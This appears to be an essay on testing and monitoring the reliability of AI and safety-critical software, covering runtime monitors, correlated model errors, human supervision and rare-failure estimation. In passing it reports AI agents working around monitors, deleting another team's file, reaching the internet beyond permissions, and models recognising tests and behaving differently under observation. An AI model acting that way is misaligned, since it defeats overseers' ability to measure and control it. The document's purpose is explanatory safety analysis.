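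Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* explains that a company cannot establish by testing whether versions of its own program fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together roughly once in ten billion hours. If they instead fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing still has a 92% chance of including no joint failure. The company could then believe its system was about a thousand times safer than it is.

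AI has made it cheap to write extra versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment, replacing the students with AI coding agents from five suppliers that wrote in three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. On the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times if their failures had been independent.

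Most of the joint failures came from one misunderstanding. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many did this by calculating the circle that passes through all three. When the points form a long, thin triangle, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that covers them. Using a different supplier or programming language did not prevent the error.

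Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group only 419. But the groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures. Voting removed the unusual faults of a few bad programs but not the common fault, because whenever two of the three programs had it, they outvoted the third. The experiment used only one specification, so the size of the benefit could be quite different for others.

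### Different AI models, same mistakes

Developers often have one AI model check another's work, or let several models vote. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

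Different models also tend to make the same mistakes in law and forecasting. On Colombian law questions, models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, which was right 90.5% of the time. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

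Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula from survey statistics then gives:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes

A hundred judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. This task may exaggerate the problem a little, because people also disagree about many of the items, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct.

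Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), compared with the 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. Voting can't fix these failures because no model gives the right answer. However, 17 problems is a small sample, and a mistake in the answer key could also make every model appear to fail.

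A company that has three AI models review an agent's actions should not multiply their error rates to estimate how often all three will fail at once, because the failures may share a cause. Safeguards of different kinds are less likely to fail for the same reason. For example, a setting that prevents an agent from deleting other people's files still works when a reviewing model misunderstands what the agent is doing.

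### Switching to a simpler controller

Voting requires several components that can each do the whole job, but with a runtime monitor, the backup only has to keep the system out of danger. The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which Lui Sha described in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008) calls it a way to retain the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

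A Simplex system has an untrusted controller, such as a neural network that drives a car, and a simple backup controller that engineers have verified, such as a program that brakes. (Engineers can prove things about the backup that they cannot prove about the network.) Many times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The untrusted controller outputs an action.
2. The monitor calculates where that action would leave the system.
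3. It checks whether the backup could still keep the system safe from there.
4. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, the backup takes over.

The third step is the most important, because a monitor that waited for an actual violation would always act too late to prevent it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

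Suppose a car is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v. The neural network keeps commanding an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks every tenth of a second.

| Moment | Speed (m/s) | Distance to wall (m) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Monitor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
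| Now | 20.0 | 43.0 | 40.0 | |
| After 0.1 s of acceleration | 20.2 | 41.0 | 40.8 | Allow |
| After another 0.1 s | 20.4 | 39.0 | 41.6 | Refuse, and brake instead |

The backup takes over at 20.2 metres per second and stops the car about 20 centimetres from the wall. The car would still stop in time if the neural network produced random numbers, because the monitor keeps it out of any state in which braking could not prevent a crash. Developers can therefore retrain the network without verifying the monitor and backup again.

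The guarantee holds only if the monitor's information is correct. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it will hit the wall at almost 13 metres per second. Engineers can assume wet roads all the time, but then the monitor will interrupt a lot of safe driving. The monitor also needs the wall's position. If this comes from the same neural network that is driving, the monitor will also miss any object the network misses.

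A monitor is not always worth having. Hobbs and colleagues point out that it adds cost, parts that can break and ways for an attacker to get in. If a simple controller can do the whole job, engineers should use it alone.

### A safe following distance

Other cars move, so a monitor for traffic also needs assumptions about what their drivers might do. In 2017 the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a set of such assumptions called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). One of its rules is a minimum distance to the car in front:

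d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / (2·b) − w² / (2·B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car in front. The formula assumes the worst plausible case. The driver in front suddenly brakes as hard as a car can (B). The car behind accelerates at rate a for the response time t, then brakes at a moderate rate b until it stops. The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

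Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour). With a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2, moderate braking of 4 and hard braking of 8 metres per second squared:

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres

This is the two-second gap that many driving instructors teach. If a Simplex design used it as the switching rule, the AI could drive freely until the gap was about to fall below the minimum, and then the car would brake.

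The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A response time of one second raises it to 56.5 metres. If the car behind also brakes at 8 metres per second squared, 13 metres is enough. If the car in front hits a parked lorry and stops dead, the last term disappears and the car behind needs 65 metres. Somebody has to decide which of these cases a car must be ready for, because the choice cannot be determined by mathematics alone. On a busy motorway, other drivers will repeatedly cut in front of a car that leaves 65 metres.

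RSS is meant to ensure that a car will not cause a collision if it follows the rules and perceives the road correctly, but somebody else can still drive into it.

### Auto GCAS

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has the best record of any runtime monitor discussed here. The untrusted controller it monitors is the pilot. The F-16 version continually calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up at 5g, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system performs the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

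Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who fainted during a turn at nearly 9g over Arizona in May 2016. The F-16 went into a dive and lost more than 9,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice warned of the altitude and then ordered the pilot to pull up. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. The unconscious student heard none of this. Around the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over and levelled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

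The Air Force Research Laboratory, in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths and, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), 26% of aircraft losses. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes.

Counting rescues requires judging what would have happened without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three rescues of F-22 fighters, while the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, counted one. In one of the disputed cases, the system only sounded an alert, and the pilot pulled up. The record is impressive even on the lower count.

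The design's first priority was to do no harm, its second was not to interfere with the pilot, and its third was to prevent collisions. The system therefore stays off during landing and refuelling, and pilots can switch it off at other times. To find out how late it could act, engineers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They then set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained, after an alert pilot would already have reacted. One pilot told researchers that a single false alarm would probably make pilots turn the system off.

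The problem Auto GCAS addresses is easy in some respects, because the ground does not move, engineers have mapped it, and pulling up is nearly always safe.

### When stopping is dangerous

A backup controller needs a safe state to take the system to. For an aeroplane this may be circling at a safe height, and for a spacecraft an orbit clear of other craft. Driverless cars usually stop, preferably at the side of the road, where they do not block traffic.

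On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over, as it was designed to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering company Exponent handled the technical side. They found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and had lost track of the pedestrian, although her legs were visible to one camera. After a scrape along the side, pulling over would have been reasonable, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause a second crash or hold up an ambulance. But the car chose between stopping and pulling over based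 on its perception of the scene, which had just failed. The driving software and its fallback therefore had a common cause of failure.

The designers allowed the car to travel up to 100 feet in search of a place to stop. It stopped much sooner because a rear wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's leg and turning at a different speed from the others, and a diagnostic check treated the difference as a sensor fault. This crude check did not rely on the car's perception of the scene, and it limited the damage even though nobody had designed it for that purpose.

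Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after certain collisions. A human driver who felt a bump and could not see the cause would get out and look. A driverless car cannot do that, so staying still until a person has checked is probably the better default on a city street, though it may not be on a motorway.

AI agents can also be hard to stop safely. If an agent is moving customer records from one database to another, stopping it halfway can leave some records in both places and others in neither. A shutdown command is safe only if the system also has a way to finish or reverse the work.

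### Limiting what an AI agent can do

The owner of an AI agent decides which files, accounts and websites it can reach. The principle of least privilege, a computer security rule since the 1970s, is to give a program only the permissions its task requires. If the operating system had let the agent in Gray Swan's build cache test delete only its own files, the agent could not have deleted the other team's file, whatever its reasoning. An instruction not to delete other people's files is weaker, because it works only if the model follows it.

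Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. The programmer Simon Willison warned in 2025 about agents that can read private data, read material written by strangers and send messages out. A stranger can hide an instruction in a web page, and the agent may follow it and send them the private data. Removing any one of the three permissions prevents this. Owners also have to count access that an agent can gain indirectly. OpenAI's test agents, for example, reached the internet through a service that was only supposed to supply software.

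Owners can also make some actions reversible. A deleted file can go to a bin that the agent cannot empty, and an email can wait ten minutes in an outbox. These measures help only if somebody checks the actions in time. Google delayed its faulty quota change for several weeks to allow objections, but the notice never went out. Some actions, such as publishing private data or paying a fraudster, cannot be undone, so these are the ones worth delaying for a person's approval.

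In a staged release, a developer gives a new agent to a few users first. Suppose a fault causes harm in one task out of 10,000, and customers run a million tasks a day. If everyone gets the new version at once, it will do harm about 100 times on the first day. If 1% of customers get it, they will run 10,000 tasks a day, and it will do harm about once a day. Over three days, the smaller release will cause about three harms instead of 300, and the developer will have a 95% chance of getting at least one case to learn from. The developer can learn from a case only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to the agent. Staged release also relies on the first harm being tolerable, so it is a poor defence against a fault that could cause a catastrophe the first time it occurs.

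A runtime monitor that checked each action for harm would be better than all these limits, because it would block only the harmful ones. But such a monitor is much harder to write for an agent on the internet than for a car.

| What the monitor needs | "Keep a safe distance" | "Do no harm on the internet" |
|---|---|---|
| The present situation | Two speeds and a gap, which sensors can measure | Who owns a page, what they permit and who relies on it |
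| A prediction | Braking follows known physics | Depends on what other people do next |
| A definition of harm | A collision | No agreed formula |
| A safe fallback | Brake | Varies from task to task |

The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police illustrates the first three difficulties. A true tip would have used the same form on the same website and contained the same kind of text, so a program that examined only the request could not have distinguished the false tip from a true one without knowing something about the murder.

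Even for cars, monitors mostly check simple properties. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that earlier work concentrates on collisions, staying on the road and whether a manoeuvre is possible. The paper tries to check higher-level commands, for example whether a car can still reach its checkpoints on its remaining budget while avoiding restricted areas. This is harder than checking that a car keeps its distance, but engineers can still express the requirement in numbers.

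Designers of agents can work around the problem in two ways. The first is to check something simpler than harm, such as whether a website is on an approved list or whether spending is below $50. Such rules are easy to verify, but they block some useful actions and allow some harmful ones. The second is to use another AI model as the monitor. It can consider the meaning of a message, but it is about as complicated as the agent and may make the same mistakes. A sensible design uses simple rules for the actions that could do the most damage and an AI monitor for the rest. An agent may still look for ways around either kind of check, as the Qwen agents did.

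### People as the last safeguard

Many designs leave whatever the software cannot handle to a human supervisor, as Uber's did. Psychologists had shown long before the Tempe crash that people do this badly. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it occasionally jumped twice as far as usual. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found a similar effect in 1993, when volunteers flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engine, and had to catch the faults it missed. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose system was equally reliable throughout caught far fewer of these faults than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability.

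Uber's operator in Tempe was therefore an extreme case of an ordinary weakness. Telling supervisors to concentrate will not remove it.

Suppose an AI agent asks a human supervisor to approve 300 actions a day, and one in 3,000 is harmful. On average, the supervisor will approve about 3,000 requests before a harmful one arrives, and will probably not be reading closely by then. If the agent needs approval only for its three irreversible actions a day, the supervisor has time to check each one properly.

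An automatic monitor that flags suspicious actions can reduce the supervisor's load, but false alarms limit how much it helps. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. The supervisor will see about 111 false alarms for each real one. After a few weeks, most people would start dismissing the flags without reading them, just as the pilots expected that they would switch off Auto GCAS.

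A supervisor also needs enough time and the means to act. The instructor over Arizona was alert, understood the danger and called out three times, but could not fly the student's aircraft. An agent can send hundreds of requests while its supervisor reads one. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, so supervisors may also find it harder to tell what an agent is doing.

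Airports partly counter inattention among baggage screeners by having X-ray machines sometimes insert a picture of a weapon into the image of an ordinary bag. Screeners then see weapons more often, and managers learn how many the screeners miss. A company could do the same for the people who supervise its AI agents. It would mix a few harmful requests into the ones they review, after making sure that the harmful ones will not be carried out. If the supervisors approve half of the harmful requests, the company should not count their review as a safeguard.

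## How much testing can show

Suppose a company slips 300 harmful requests into the queue that its supervisors review, and the supervisors catch all of them. They may still miss some in future, because even if they miss one in 1,000 on average, they have a 74% chance of catching all 300. Any test without failures leaves some doubt like this, whether it tests a person, a brake or an AI model, and a short formula gives the size of that doubt.

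### The rule of three

If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Statisticians conventionally rule out any p that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance, so the largest p they cannot rule out satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n as the 95% upper limit on the failure probability, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the supervisors, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. If one trial fails, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n.

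*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how much test driving it would take to show that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least that safe, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

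Even a car with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because it has a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The developer could instead allow for some deaths and compare the two rates, but that takes longer. If the cars really have a 20% lower death rate than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing it would take about 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate, which would take the fleet two months. Driverless fleets are now much larger than 100 cars and can cover these distances, but they do so on public roads, after somebody has already decided to allow them there.

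AI agents go through trials much faster than cars do. Suppose the copies of one agent together take ten million actions a day, and each action has a one-in-a-million chance of being disastrous. They would cause an average of ten disasters a day. Yet a developer who tested 100,000 actions before release would have a 90% chance of seeing no disasters.

| Test actions without a disaster | 95% upper limit per action | Disasters the test cannot rule out |
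|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 a day |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 30 a day |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 a day |
| 11 billion | 1 in 3.7 billion | 1 a year |

Eleven billion actions are three years of normal use. The same ratio holds for any system. To show that it averages at most one disaster in a given period, a developer has to test it for three times that long without a disaster.

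### One failure in a billion flights

Aviation has a much stricter target. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered flight-control software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights, which means it must run for about ten billion hours on average before it fails.

| Copies under test at once | Average time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
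| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. A single failure also gives little information about the true failure rate. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the target would take more than three million years of failure-free testing on one copy.

But developers usually fix each bug they find, which lowers the failure rate, and they can try to extend the trend until it reaches the target. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. On average, each fix cut the failure rate by about three quarters. If that continued, 23 fixes would be enough to reach the target.

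Someone has to run into a bug before anyone can fix it. The 23rd bug would show up about once in 107 trillion inputs, so finding it at ten inputs a second would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find. These estimates depend on the trend continuing far beyond the data, and nobody can check whether it does.

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains that debugging has diminishing returns because bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Later bugs are harder to find, and fixing them does less good. In one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In IBM data that Littlewood cites, about a third of the faults in large systems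 would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running.

A fix can also introduce a new bug, and tests run before the fix provide no evidence about that bug. For safety-critical software, Littlewood therefore recommends treating the repaired program as new and counting only the tests run since the last fix.

### Systems that are slow to use and quick to test

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. A system that receives few inputs has few chances to fail in ten hours, so each input can have a higher failure probability without the system missing its target. If testers can also run the inputs much faster than they arrive in use, testing for even the one-in-a-billion target becomes practical. The times below assume each test takes a tenth of a second.

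| Inputs in normal use | Average test time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli call these figures optimistic because slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and someone or something has to check each answer. Flight-control software gets ten or more inputs a second, so the exception does not help there.

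Testing does help with protection systems that rarely have to act, such as the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, an English nuclear power station. To have 99% confidence that such software fails at most once in 10,000 demands, testers need about 46,000 demands without a failure. Littlewood says engineers ran a test of this kind for Sizewell B.

A very small program can be tested on every possible input, so there is no need for statistics. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a test set-up that ran 320 cases per second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has 2²⁷, or about 134 million, possible inputs. At that rate, a 32-core machine could try them all in less than four hours. A neural network that takes photographs as input cannot be tested this way, because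 even a colour image only ten pixels wide and ten high has 256³⁰⁰ possible versions, which is more than a 1 followed by 700 zeros.

Language models are somewhere in between. A developer can run thousands of copies at once and can afford three million test questions, which would cost $30,000 at one cent each. Checking the answers is harder, because for many tasks no program can tell a harmless answer from a harmful one, and a second AI model used to check them will make its own mistakes.

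### What other evidence can add

Engineers rarely rely on tests alone. They also know how a team wrote the software, what reviewers found and how similar systems behaved. Littlewood and Strigini asked in 1993 how far such prior evidence could make up for the limits of testing. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a degree of belief and updates it as results come in.

For someone who starts with no view about the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + s) chance of running for another s hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 50% chance of lasting the next 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting the next 9,000.

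Starting with a strong belief gives a better answer, but the answer then depends mostly on that belief. Suppose reviewers think a program is as likely to be excellent, meaning it fails once in a billion hours, as it is to be worse. The table shows how sure they should be, after a test with no failures, that the program is excellent.

| Clean hours | If the alternative fails once in 10,000 hours | If the alternative fails once in 10 million hours |
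|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 73% | 50.0% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 50.2% |

Reviewers can soon identify a mediocre program by testing it, but even after 100,000 hours of testing (more than eleven years), they cannot tell an excellent program from one that fails 100 times as often. If they are confident that a program is excellent, they must have been confident before the test began.

Littlewood doubts that anyone has good grounds for such confidence. Careful development is necessary for reliable software, but there is little data on how reliable carefully developed software is, and even good data would only give an average. The original requirement at Sizewell B was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Experts who weighed all the evidence agreed only on one in 1,000, which turned out to be enough after the plant's wider safety case was re-examined. The prior evidence for a new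 AI model is weaker still, because reviewers cannot read its weights as they would read a program.

Engineers can combine two modest claims into a strong one by pairing a complicated main system with a backup so simple that it may contain no faults. Suppose the main system fails once in 10,000 demands, and engineers are 99% sure that the backup is perfect. Even if an imperfect backup always failed together with the main system, the chance of both failing on a given demand would be only one in a million (0.0001 × 0.01). The calculation assumes that the main system is no more likely to fail if the backup has a fault. Littlewood finds this more plausible than assuming that two imperfect programs fail independently, an assumption that the Knight and Leveson experiment had shown to be wrong. The same argument could apply to a runtime monitor for an AI component if engineers could be that sure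 of the monitor and of the information it receives.

### When test results do not carry over to use

The rule of three is valid only if the test cases resemble real use, the trials are independent, the system doesn't change, and it behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Engineers can often meet these conditions for a reactor's shutdown software, but each one is hard to meet with AI.

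Suppose an agent never fails on ordinary tasks but fails once in 1,000 on an unusual kind that makes up 1% of real work. Its true failure rate is one in 100,000. If the test contains only ordinary tasks, three million clean runs will give an upper limit of one in a million, which is ten times too low. This mistake is easy to make with general-purpose models because nobody knows in advance what people will ask them to do. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that even innocently rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The instructions and software around a model matter too, as OpenAI found when it reran its hacking test with the set-up from its public products.

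Test runs are not independent when developers repeat the same tasks. Running each of 1,000 tasks 1,000 times gives a million runs, but if an agent's success depends mainly on the task, these amount to only 1,000 independent trials. The upper limit is then three in 1,000 rather than three in a million. Runs can also lose their independence when agents influence one another, as OpenAI's test agents did through their message board.

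AI systems also change often, as developers release new versions, rewrite instructions and connect new tools. A new version may be safer, as Claude Opus 5.5 was in Gray Swan's cheating tests, but a developer cannot know this without testing again. Littlewood's advice to restart the count after every fix matters more for AI, because retraining can alter billions of weights at once, while an ordinary bug fix alters a few lines of code. An agent that keeps notes between tasks can change its behaviour even without an update.

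### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as US law allowed. The cars would have kept passing the official test however many times regulators repeated it.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because tests often look artificial. Suppose an agent does something disastrous in one of every 1,000 real tasks, recognises 99% of tests, and behaves perfectly in the tests it recognises. It will fail in one of every 100,000 tests. Running more tests will measure that rate more precisely, but it will still be 100 times lower than the rate in real tasks.

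In the replay of the UK AISI incident, Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but it also suspected more often than Mythos 5 that it was being tested. A clean result is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test than when it does not, though this suspicion doesn't prove that Opus 5.5 would have attacked in a real situation.

A model can also make the opposite mistake, as Mythos 5 did when it mistook real people for simulated characters. If a model takes more risks when it thinks the situation is simulated, tests may exaggerate how dangerous it is in ordinary use, but they may also show how it will behave when it mistakes ordinary use for a test.

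Developers can make tests harder to recognise by basing them on records of real use. OpenAI's "deployment simulation" estimates how often a model misbehaves on prompts like those it would receive after release. But according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), the method loses precision when the misbehaviour is rare. Developers can also search a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

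### Right on average, but not every time

Most published test scores are averages. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much an average can hide. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues then calculated the chance that a model would get all four variants in a group right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

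The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. The last column below shows what the score on the stricter measure would have been if every answer had the same independent chance of being right.

| Model | One try | All 16 right | All 16 right, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
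| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The real scores are higher than the last column because errors cluster on particular questions. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, getting it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts. The other three variants produced only 11 wrong answers between them. A developer who had tested only those three would have concluded that the models could do the task.

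Letting a model reason for longer helps with some errors but not others. With less reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks. Visual mistakes made up 73% of all the models' wrong answers, so many errors would remain even with more reasoning.

The scores do not show how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People working alone with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' average. Nobody gave people the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly, so there is no human score on the strict measure. Still, Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try but 29.4 points behind on the strict measure, so someone choosing a model for a job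 in which every mistake matters would learn much more from the strict score.

### Making rare failures happen more often

If waiting for failures takes too long, testers can try to make them happen sooner, for example through simulation. A thousand driving simulators, each running ten times faster than real time at 25 miles per hour, could cover RAND's 275 million miles in 46 days.

Simulated miles are evidence of safety only if the simulator reproduces whatever causes accidents. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash assumed perfect sensors, so they could show how well its braking would have worked, but not how often its radar would miss a pedestrian. Engineers can check a simulator by recreating the same situations on a track and comparing the results. According to Littlewood, the aircraft and nuclear industries have long been able to simulate real operation accurately, and in some industrial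 projects later use confirmed the predictions from such tests. Simulations of the rarest accidents are the hardest to check because there are few real accidents to compare them with.

Simulation becomes far more efficient if testers make dangerous situations more common and then correct for the change, a method called importance sampling. Suppose the driver ahead brakes violently on one trip in 10,000, and a driverless car crashes on 1% of those trips and no others. The crash rate is one in a million trips. Testers could instead simulate 10,000 trips, have the driver ahead brake violently on half of them, and see about 50 crashes. Violent braking was 5,000 times more common than in reality, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash. The 50 crashes therefore count as 0.01 crashes in 10,000 trips, which is one in a million.

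In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng and colleagues trained the simulated cars around the car under test to create dangerous situations at the right moments. This cut the time needed to estimate the crash rate by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 compared with simulating ordinary traffic. They also tested a real car on tracks with virtual traffic around it. The method depends on knowing how people normally drive. In the braking example, if drivers actually brake violently on one trip in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low.

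With a language model, testers can make the model itself more dangerous. Angell and colleagues did this by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to push it towards harmful answers. They sampled answers from the altered model and weighted each harmful one by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered model. If the altered model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

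The team checked the method by asking the original models each question 10,000 times. Importance sampling gave matching estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The check also showed that a single try can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests on one try, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries.

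These requests tested for misuse, but the team found the method similarly efficient for estimating how often models made things up or flattered the user, which can cause accidents. The method requires access to a model's internals, a reliable judge of harm, and an altered model that fails in the same ways as the original. The check used 10,000 answers per question, so it provides little evidence about failures much rarer than one in 10,000. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses a similar approach and explains that rarer failures matter because, if a billion people run agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure will happen often.

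### Extrapolating from the worst outputs

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that had not appeared in testing. A prompt that gets a safe answer in testing may have a small chance of getting a harmful one later. They measured this chance for each test prompt and used the ten riskiest to work out how the highest risk grows with the number of prompts.

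Researchers found that the risk from the riskiest prompt rises in a regular pattern as the number of prompts grows. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 10⁻⁶ chance of causing harm, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts.

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Chance of harm from the riskiest prompt |
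|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 6.5% |

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts by generating large sets of prompts, forecasting from a small part of each set and comparing the result with the rest. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all set sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the riskiest ten. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown, but only in multiple-choice questions.

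Most of the misuse forecasts estimated the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence, which takes much less compute to calculate than the chance of any harmful answer. Angell and colleagues' sampling method estimates the broader chance with less compute, and they found that their estimates could also predict the risk from prompts they had not tested.

Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts come from the same source as the real ones. A new kind of user, or an attacker who adapts to the model, breaks this assumption. They also checked their forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test. A developer who tests 1,000 prompts and then serves a billion is extrapolating by a factor of a million. The trend may continue that far, but the developer will not find out by testing, as with Butler and Finelli's 23rd bug.

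## What mathematical proof can show

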